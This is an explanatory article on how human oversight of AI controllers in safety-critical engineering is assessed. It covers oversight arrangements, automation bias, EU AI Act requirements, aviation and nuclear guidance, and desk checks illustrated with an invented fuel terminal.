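# Human oversight of AI in safety-critical engineering: how it is assessed and where it fails

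## Why engineers place a person over an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning a person to monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. That person may be a process operator who watches an automatic controller, a safety driver in a test vehicle, or an engineer who must sign a calculation that an AI drafted. People in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits supervised automatic control long before those industries used machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

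*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, sets two conditions for human oversight. First, it must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation designates particular people and trains them for it, so someone who merely happens to be in the control room does not qualify. Second, it is effective only to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

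The question matters most in safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Tank-filling controllers and autopilots are examples. Software used in an engineering office is a less obvious case, because an error in a relief-valve calculation can cause physical harm only after the valve is built.

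### What the person is there to supply

Engineers add a person partly because they cannot verify the AI to the standard they expect of other parts. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give the requirement for civil aircraft electronics as a catastrophic fault rate of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies compare an error rate of that size with the 97.0 per cent accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is rough, because a mislabelled photograph is not equivalent to a catastrophic fault. Still, three errors in a hundred is 30 million times one in a billion, and a person who caught 999 of every 1,000 errors would reduce the rate by a factor of only 1,000. The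 lack of verification is a good reason to add safeguards, but it does not justify assuming that one attentive person is enough. The safeguards the National Academies suggest include fault detection and additional sensors such as radar and lidar.

A tester can compare a conventional component with its written specification. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification, so nobody can look up the correct response to an input unlike any of them. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) adds that an AI system's safety depends on the other equipment, the people and their procedures, and the conditions of use, rather than being intrinsic to the system. Human oversight depends on its setting too, so a good operator in one control room may be a useless safeguard in another.

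Situations that nobody planned for also arise in plants and on roads, and designers count on a person to improvise. Bainbridge (1983) noted the odd consequence that operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Researchers on AI oversight still cite this short paper on process control, *Ironies of Automation*.

Engineers also place a person over an AI system so that someone can answer for the result. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of the Dagstuhl seminar, lists accountability alongside risk reduction among the purposes of oversight, and the European Union's AI Act makes oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an accident, much as the front of a car absorbs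 an impact, while the faulty system stays in service. This arrangement provides someone to hold responsible, but it may not reduce risk at all.

Finally, organisations keep some judgements for people. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies as guidance for the computers that run physical plant. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and advises that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these settings because they are unreliable and tend to fabricate plausible data. Better models could weaken that reason, but they would not remove other reservations. Bainbridge thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and Gaube and colleagues count judgements about justice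 and fairness among an overseer's tasks.

### An invented fuel terminal

At a hypothetical fuel terminal, an AI controls the filling of a storage tank while one operator watches and can close the inlet valve. Once every ten years on average, the AI loses control of the level and the tank keeps filling. A high-level alarm sounds, and if nobody closes the valve within 15 minutes, the tank overflows.

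Engineers call each such event a demand on the safeguard, and the chance that the safeguard does not work when needed is its probability of failure on demand. Write *p* for the operator's. If the alarm always sounds and nothing else can stop the flow, then

overflows per year = 0.1 × *p*.

If the operator fails on every demand (*p* = 1), the operator makes no difference and the tank overflows once in ten years. If the operator fails on one demand in ten (*p* = 0.1), it overflows once in a century. The value of the human check depends entirely on *p*, which cannot be inferred from the operator's job title or the existence of a valve.

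### Who sees what, and when

"A human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. Most of them fit one of six arrangements, which differ in whether the person or the AI system acts first, what the person has seen before judging, and what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Order of events | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The AI proposes, the person approves, the action follows | The state of the plant and the proposal | The action does not happen |
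| Watching with takeover | The AI acts while the person watches and can intervene | The state of the plant and status reports | The AI's action stands |
| Serial review | The AI produces an output, then the person checks it | The AI's output, often before forming a view | Depends on whether release needs a signature |
| Parallel judgement | Both judge the case separately, then a stated rule combines the answers | The case without the AI's answer | The rule has only one answer to work with |
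| Person first, AI as checker | The person decides or acts, then the AI checks | The case alone, until the checker objects | The checker may still step in |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | The AI settles most cases and refers the rest | Only the referred cases | The case waits, or a default applies |

In its strict sense, human in the loop means that the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. Hobbs and Li think this suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to learn the state of the system and weigh the proposal. At the terminal, the AI might propose tonight's transfer, and pumping would begin once the operator approved it.

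How much such an agreement contributes depends on what the person can change. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner for a driver. It can offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver from the first decision about where and when to travel. In the first version, the driver can only halt the process. They expect the most from the third version, but their argument is theoretical and they did not test it in an experiment. For a tank, the power to stop the process may be all that safety requires, because a tank does not overflow once its inlet valve is closed. An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe stopped state, so someone has to keep flying it.

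Watching with takeover puts the human *on* the loop, meaning that the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The invented terminal works this way. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a gate and the watcher a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation levels treats the difference as just one more step. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. If the person dozes off, production therefore stops at level 5 but continues at level 6. Hobbs and Li recommend the watching role where human decisions may be too slow and the AI does not need approval for every action. CISA is warier of AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises plant owners to limit such control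 without a human in the loop.

The same person can hold both positions. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver confirms each lane change and can override the route, but cannot correct an emergency braking manoeuvre once it begins, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. An assessor therefore has to consider each decision separately. The terminal operator might approve a transfer and then monitor it, and would be checking an operation he had started. Baum and Laux see a conflict of roles there, and suggest that a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation review the pattern of decisions. Such a reviewer can get the AI retrained or restricted, but a weekly review of the logs comes too late to stop an overflow on the night it happens.

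In serial review, the AI produces an output and a person then checks it. For example, a radiologist corrects a drafted report, or an engineer goes through an AI's list of hazards. The term describes the order in which people see information, so serial review often overlaps with approval. The reviewer starts from the AI's answer and may find it hard to think of what it left out.

A parallel arrangement is meant to prevent this. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and a stated rule combines the two answers, for instance "stop if either says stop". The designer hopes to make the safeguards independent, so that one's failure does not make the other's more likely. Hiding the answers helps but does not guarantee independence. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician has adopted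 its way of assessing risk, and keeps it even when overriding the system. A shared instrument can also make both judgments wrong. If the terminal's operator and its AI both read the level from one gauge, a stuck gauge gives both the same wrong reading.

In the fifth arrangement, the person acts and the machine checks. The best-documented case in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, uses no machine learning. The pilot flies while the system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. It takes control only after the point at which a human pilot would have reacted, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and Li counted in 2023 that it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since it entered the fleet in 2014. Its designers required it to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority, and the work took more than three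 decades. Because the system is simple and engineers fully understand how it works, its success is weak evidence of how a learned checker would perform, but it shows that the person need not always be the one who checks.

Escalation sends a person only the cases that the AI's own confidence measure marks as doubtful. This saves labour, but a staffing level based on the average number of doubtful cases is inadequate when one cause makes hundreds of cases doubtful at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how a power failure across nearly a third of San Francisco affected the company's driverless cars. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the late responses added to congestion on streets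 that were already jammed. Waymo paused the service in the area, and has since given the cars information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively. Escalation also misses errors that the AI makes with high confidence, because those never reach a person. The National Academies list the ability to recognise an input outside a system's competence among the things machine learning still needs for safety work.

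### Three aims, in rising order of difficulty

Within the same arrangement, the person may be expected to achieve different things. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last.

Handover means that a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person needs to be aware enough of the situation to take over safely. At the terminal, the alarm signals the failure, and the operator has to understand it and shut the valve.

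Error detection requires more of the overseer, who has to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it, possibly without an alarm. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, on the overseer's ability, and on whether the available intervention works. For example, an operator who notices that the indicated level has not changed for an hour while the pump was running has detected an error before the alarm sounds.

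The third aim is synergy, meaning that the person and the AI perform better together than either would alone. This requires the person to step in when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, because human intervention has its own risks. An operator who shut the valve at every flicker of the display would prevent every overflow but make the terminal unworkable.

An assessor should ask which of these a company is claiming. Evidence that the operator closes the valve promptly after an alarm supports a claim about handover, but it does not show whether he would notice a frozen gauge. A claim of synergy needs figures for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

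### What automation leaves to the operator

All three aims depend on a person who can do the job when needed. Bainbridge argues that automation itself undermines that ability. In her account, the designer considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

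An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. People also retrieve knowledge more slowly when they seldom use it, and they do not retain classroom teaching without practice. An operator who has only been monitoring also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to learn what the process was doing. A sudden failure leaves no time for this. It also tends to require unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have declined needs more skill than normal.

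Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Designers therefore install an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. The traditional solution is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

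The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than a person, but now asks a person to confirm that the computer is controlling it well. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster and weighs more variables than the operator can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if the company automated because human judgement was inadequate for the task, the monitor has "an impossible task". Machine learning arguably makes this worse, since there may be no written rule to check the output against, even afterwards.

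Bainbridge reasoned from industrial experience and a limited set of studies, and gave no figure for how much skill an operator loses in a year. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects supporting evidence from studies of sustained AI use, which report skill loss, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. It adds that people who start out with AI may never acquire the skills. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983, that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in plants, but also credits human-in-the-loop work with keeping people trained. These claims can both be true, because operators who make real decisions every day get practice that those who only watch the system do not.

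The operator at the terminal may work for years without facing a genuine loss of level control, but closing a valve takes far less skill than steadying a disturbed process. Bainbridge considered manual shut-down usable where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Fifteen minutes meets that condition, although some manual operators spent at least that long just orienting themselves. Where shut-down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised making it automatic. Anyone who relies on the operator at such a terminal should be able to explain why the valve does not close automatically.

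### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

Bainbridge remarked that an operator will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is now called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Definitions of the two vary. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work and treats the failure to monitor as bias, but traces both to excessive trust. For an assessor, it is more practical to use complacency for how much a person checks and bias for what the person does with the evidence, because the remedies differ. Experiments have measured both, and the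 results depend heavily on the task and on how often the automation errs.

Two kinds of error follow. One is an omission error, in which the operator fails to act because the automation raised no warning. Suppose the high-level alarm at the terminal has failed and the level trend on the screen climbs past its usual stopping point. The operator, who has come to assume the tank is safe when no alarm sounds, does not look at the trend. CISA similarly warns that operators may miss critical information if the AI misses it.

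An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation when contrary evidence was available. This time the alarm sounds, and the AI's display gives a faulty sensor as the cause and recommends a reset. The operator presses reset even though a second gauge shows the level still rising. By then, some of the 15 minutes have passed.

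## Finding what the rules require of the human role

The operator's employer and the AI's supplier could both have foreseen his error in pressing reset at the invented terminal. Whether any rule required them to guard against it depends on the equipment, the sector and the date. An assessor first finds the rules that apply, then checks what kind of requirement they impose. Some require a design feature, such as a stop button, and others require a procedure, such as training the operator. Few require evidence that the oversight works, so a company can comply in full without knowing its value of *p*.

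### What Article 14 asks of the supplier

In Europe the main legal text is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, including those from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

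The article then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The reset recommendation illustrates what each would mean at a terminal where the article applied.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. The supplier might have to explain that the AI cannot tell a stuck gauge from a steady level, and put the second gauge's reading where the operator will see it.

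The operator must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This clause is the weakest of the five because a supplier could argue that a warning in the manual satisfies it, and it does not require anyone to show that the warning changes what operators do when the system recommends a reset.

The operator must be able to interpret the AI's output correctly. "Sensor fault" could mean that the AI compared two gauges and found that one had failed, or only that the level rose faster than usual. An operator who cannot tell which it means has little basis for deciding how much to trust the diagnosis.

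The human overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The terminal operator can override the system by controlling the inlet valve directly. Nobody can reverse an overflow, so this clause is useful at the terminal only before the tank is full.

Finally, he must be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters for a tank because if the button switches off the AI but leaves the inlet valve open, the tank keeps filling.

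All five clauses concern what the design makes possible, so a supplier can meet them with design features and instructions. Article 14 sets no measure or threshold for how far oversight must reduce harm, although the word "effectively" could be read as requiring the supplier to measure this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists seven ways to verify the Article 14 requirement and classifies all of them as process-based controls, not tests. A system could therefore comply whether its operator fails on one demand in ten or nine in ten.

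Article 14 requires more than one reviewer only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Both people start from the AI's answer, so this is serial review done twice. The article has no equivalent requirement for industrial plant.

### What the deployer must do

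The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same online edition, requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An assessor can check most of these procedural demands in rosters and training records. Authority is harder to check on paper, because a job description may grant it to an operator who in practice needs a supervisor's permission to stop a transfer.

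The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Otherwise, the deployer may organise its staff and resources as it likes.

It must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Six months of logs may reveal a fault that recurs weekly. At the terminal, the AI loses control of the level once in ten years on average, so six months of logs have only about one chance in twenty of including such an event. They could still show how often the operator acknowledged minor alarms without looking at the trend, which may be more useful to an assessor.

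### Which products the Act reaches, and when

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the wording of both articles but postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

One route is Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses. The entry that matters most to engineers is critical infrastructure. According to a summary by RTR, Austria's telecommunications regulator, it covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

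The other route is product law. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the rules.

Article 14 applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I but not to those in Section B. Section A includes lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, an unofficial copy of the amended list. Aviation, rail, road vehicles and marine equipment are in Section B, where the requirements apply through each sector's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

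| Where the AI is a safety component | How Article 14 reaches it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating or electricity supply; road traffic; critical digital infrastructure | Directly, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Directly, through Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
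| Civil aviation | Through aviation rules, whose drafters must take it into account | When the Commission adopts those rules |
| Road vehicles, rail, marine equipment | Through sector laws that are to incorporate corresponding requirements | "In due course" |

The indirect routes do not carry over everything in the AI Act. For machinery, the Commission must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 14, along with four further articles, but it does not have to reflect Article 26. A factory that runs an AI-controlled press may therefore have no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer, although other workplace law may impose one. For aviation, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements "into account", which gives it more discretion than the machinery wording does.

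Even the direct route is not quite settled, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing law on Section A products already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit how parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, apply to those products. An assessor of pressure equipment should check for that decision before relying on the text of Article 14.

Older designs have a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A plant could therefore buy a new controller in 2030 that is exempt from Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For all other systems, the assessor needs to know when the first unit went on sale and what the provider has changed since.

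Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty, not limited to high-risk systems, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union softened this duty in the Omnibus, which states that companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

### How a system can fall outside

The amended definition of a safety component covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and also components whose failure would endanger them. The supplier of the terminal's AI might call it a tool for efficient filling, but that would not be enough to exclude it from the definition. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that times lift doors, which may be intended for efficient operation but could injure someone if it malfunctions. An AI that can overfill a fuel tank seems to fit the same description.

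The tank's controller could still fall outside Article 14. Annex III names gas but not liquid fuel, and the controller may not be part of any Annex I product that needs third-party assessment. On the same site, an AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown would match one of the Commission's own examples for explosive atmospheres. Two systems a few metres apart could therefore have quite different legal requirements. For the tank, the owner would have to use process-safety rules to determine how much risk reduction can be credited to an operator.

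The presence of an operator can also help keep a system out of the high-risk category. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that refers readers to draft guidelines, the high-risk systems differ only slightly from the excluded ones. The Commission treats as high-risk an AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about matters such as shutdown. It excludes an AI that warns a grid control centre of impending outages, reasoning that the system does not act by itself, only widens the operator's options, and is one precaution among several. It excludes another anomaly detector because, in its view, a human operator checks the results and the AI merely enriches the decision.

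In the outage example, the Commission notes that a wrong warning would not cause an outage. This addresses false alarms but not failures to warn, which can lead to omission errors by operators who depend on the warnings. The company would then be citing the operator as a reason not to apply the article meant to make the operator effective. The argument is sound only if the other precautions would work without the warning, and an assessor should ask for evidence that they would.

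### Aviation: three levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the detailed requirements for aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classified AI into four levels by its relationship to the human user. Level 0 covers automated information gathering with no link to decisions. The other three levels differ in how much authority the person keeps.

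At Level 1, the AI assists by gathering information, analysing it or supporting a decision, but the person decides. An AI that suggested a diversion airport and left the pilot to choose whether to go there would be Level 1.

At Level 2, the AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. EASA introduced the term "human-AI teaming" for this level in its 2024 guidance. The person no longer makes every decision but still supervises, so Level 2 includes what engineers elsewhere call a human on the loop.

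Level 3 is advanced automation, with limited or no human intervention in real time. The user may be remote or, as EASA (2026) put it when announcing its latest guidance, "not present during the operation". A safety case at this level can rely on someone noticing a fault and correcting it in time only if the designer has shown that a remote person can do so.

The level describes a person's authority but does not ensure that they have the time or information to use it. EASA warns in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and calls for a workable role that covers training, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Showing that the system has a stop button would hardly be enough to answer that. The question comes closer to a demand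 for evidence than anything in Article 14, but EASA offers it as a prompt for early discussions, not as a rule.

EASA's AI-specific texts are still proposals or guidance. The closest to law is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14. Charlotte Bailey's news article *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* reports that the three-month consultation concerned AI assistance and human-AI teaming. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. The EASA conference paper does not mention a second notice among the agency's recent work, so an applicant in late 2026 should check whether one has appeared.

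EASA released proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. An applicant can use the paper to anticipate what EASA will ask for, but cannot cite compliance with it as approval.

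EASA applies a similar test to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

### Nuclear plants and industrial control

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) numbers its levels of AI use differently from EASA. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 describes four levels, from machine assistance for human decisions to fully autonomous operation. At Level 3, the machine makes decisions under human supervision, which EASA would call Level 2. An assessor who reads "Level 3" in a supplier's brochure needs to ask which scale it refers to, because an operator supervises at the NRC's Level 3 but there may be no supervisor at EASA's. The plan prepares NRC staff to review AI applications and does not itself require a licensee to install a feature or run a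 trial.

For industrial control systems, the closest counterpart is the guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. It states that humans are accountable for functional safety, and it advises designing systems to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. The guidance is not legally binding, so the owner of the hypothetical terminal may keep an operator who only watches, but should be able to explain why the AI does not need approval for each transfer.

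### Standards still in draft

A technical standard could give a supplier something more definite to check than the word "effectively". It could also carry legal weight, because under the AI Act a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal.

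No such standard exists yet for human oversight. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The oversight standard has reached public comment as prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. According to DIN's project description, the draft contains requirements and guidance, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. A standard this general is unlikely to specify how quickly a tank operator must close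 a valve.

The delay affects some manufacturers that would otherwise assess their own products, which certain product laws allow if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Union's Omnibus, a manufacturer of a Section A product that contains high-risk AI may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue instead, for all the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. Until a standard or specification covers human oversight, the manufacturer will need an outside body to assess the product.

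The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, which offers guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems for organisations of all types. It builds on ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on keeping AI systems controllable. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote, on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Even a final version would not by itself create the AI Act's presumption of compliance, and because the document gives guidance, it is a poor basis for a pass-or-fail claim. If a supplier says that its product "complies with ISO/IEC 42105", the assessor should ask which edition it used and what it measured.

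## Checking on paper whether the person could intervene

Before anyone runs a trial, an assessor can find that some human checks cannot work. If the stop button has no working connection to the valve, or the operator needs 20 minutes to act and has 15, even a vigilant operator cannot intervene successfully, and the drawings and rosters may show this. A desk check compares the job as the company describes it with what the equipment, display and shift pattern allow. It costs little, and a failure is more informative than a pass, which only justifies going on to a trial.

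### Four conditions, and the evidence for each

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk. The person needs causal power, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and how to avert it. They need self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

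They reached these conditions by argument and did not test them on operators. That matters little for a desk check, because someone who lacked any of the four probably could not be relied on to prevent an overflow. The harder part is finding evidence that the conditions are met. An assessor at the invented terminal could ask the following.

| Condition | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Does the "close valve" button still work if the AI's controller has crashed? | Wiring diagram, record of the last test |
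| Causal power | Can the operator stop the flow if the inlet valve itself has stuck? | Piping diagram showing a second valve or a pump stop |
| Epistemic access | Would the screen look any different if the main gauge froze? | Display mock-up, drawn once for normal filling and once for a frozen gauge |
| Epistemic access | Does the operator know the correct response without looking it up? | Written alarm response, training and drill records |
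| Self-control | Is someone rested, present and free of other duties throughout every transfer? | Shift roster, list of other duties, cover for breaks |
| Fitting intentions | Can the operator stop a transfer without permission or penalty? | Written right to stop production, bonus rules, records of past stops |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. Examples are a broken stop button and a working button in a workplace where everyone ignores the person who presses it. An expensive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still real. A reviewer can sometimes spot a pseudo-option at the terminal from the wiring diagram. If the operator's command passes through the AI's controller, the button stops working when the controller crashes, which is when the operator needs it.

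The valve raises a similar problem. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), British guidance for sites much like the invented one, describes an alarm safeguard as a chain of four elements: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the final element that makes the plant safe. For full independence, each must differ from the elements that other safeguards use and from whatever started the event. The terminal's operator closes the same inlet valve that the AI was controlling, which works if the AI has miscalculated the level but not if the valve has stuck open.

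Gaube and colleagues divide epistemic access into having the information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A mock-up shows whether the second gauge's reading is on the screen, and gives some idea of whether anyone would notice it. It does not show whether operators would recognise a gap between the two gauges as a sign of a fault, so the assessor should show the picture to several of them and ask what it means. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) pass on useful questions for such a session in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of 12 articles. Can the operator tell why the system did one thing instead of another, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it?

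Sterz and colleagues include the ability to stay attentive in self-control, which also covers sobriety and sleep. Their example is supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A roster can show a long run of night shifts but not mind-wandering, which researchers have had to measure in experiments. It can also show whether the operator has conflicting duties. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which deals with equipment that nuclear plant staff operate by hand during a fire, advises that the people assigned to this work should not also have firefighting, security or control-room duties during the same fire. By the same reasoning, a terminal operator who must leave the control room to meet the emergency services should not count as available to close the valve.

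Intentions are the hardest of the four to check on paper, though records can show what incentives people have. A manager who is rewarded for throughput and also responsible for stopping unsafe transfers has conflicting roles. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability can help or hinder oversight, because a person who expects to justify a decision may pay closer attention, but one who must file a report after every override may decide not to override.

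A written right to stop production deals with part of this. After a fatal refinery fire near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, the US Chemical Safety Board named stop-work authority among the tools employees need to do their jobs safely (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2024). The assessor should also ask when someone last used the right and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has stopped a transfer in ten years, the operators may have had no reason to, or they may doubt that they can really use the right.

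Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If the operator lacks any of these, the company has no good grounds for blaming him after an overflow, and the desk check can also show this before an accident happens.

They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, such as interface design, exhaustion and time pressure. Training is the only factor they link to all four conditions, which may explain why companies use it so readily, but it cannot fix a disconnected button.

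### Task analysis and the time budget

An operator can meet all four conditions and still be too slow. An assessor checks for this with task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and records what the person needs at each step, how long it takes and what could go wrong. The Process Safety Leadership Group recommends drawing up a timeline with someone who actually does the work, then comparing it with the written instructions and the process engineering and treating any differences as findings. The assessor then looks for errors that could cause an overflow and for conditions that make them more likely. In the group's example, someone opens the wrong valve during a transfer between tanks. The contributing conditions are poor valve labels, a single radio channel to the control room and a large number of new operators.

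The group divides an operator's response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. At the terminal, these steps are noticing the alarm, working out whether the level is really rising, deciding to close the valve, and closing it. The last step includes the time the valve takes to close, because fuel keeps flowing until then.

| Step | Minutes, one alarm | Minutes, several alarms |
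|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnose the cause | 4 | 9 |
| Decide what to do | 2 | 2 |
| Act, including valve closure | 3 | 3 |
| **Total needed** | **11** | **16** |
| Available before overflow | 15 | 15 |

With one alarm, the operator needs 11 of the 15 minutes, so the check passes. With several alarms at once, diagnosis takes nine minutes and the total rises to 16, so the check fails even though the operator, the valve and the training are the same.

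An assessor should take the second case seriously, because whatever makes the AI lose control of the level may also disturb pumps, flows and neighbouring tanks, each with its own alarm. In its report on the Ohio fire, the Chemical Safety Board also called for adequate safeguards for managing alarm floods. The designer should therefore list every alarm this failure would set off, and the assessor should estimate how long diagnosis would take with all of them sounding.

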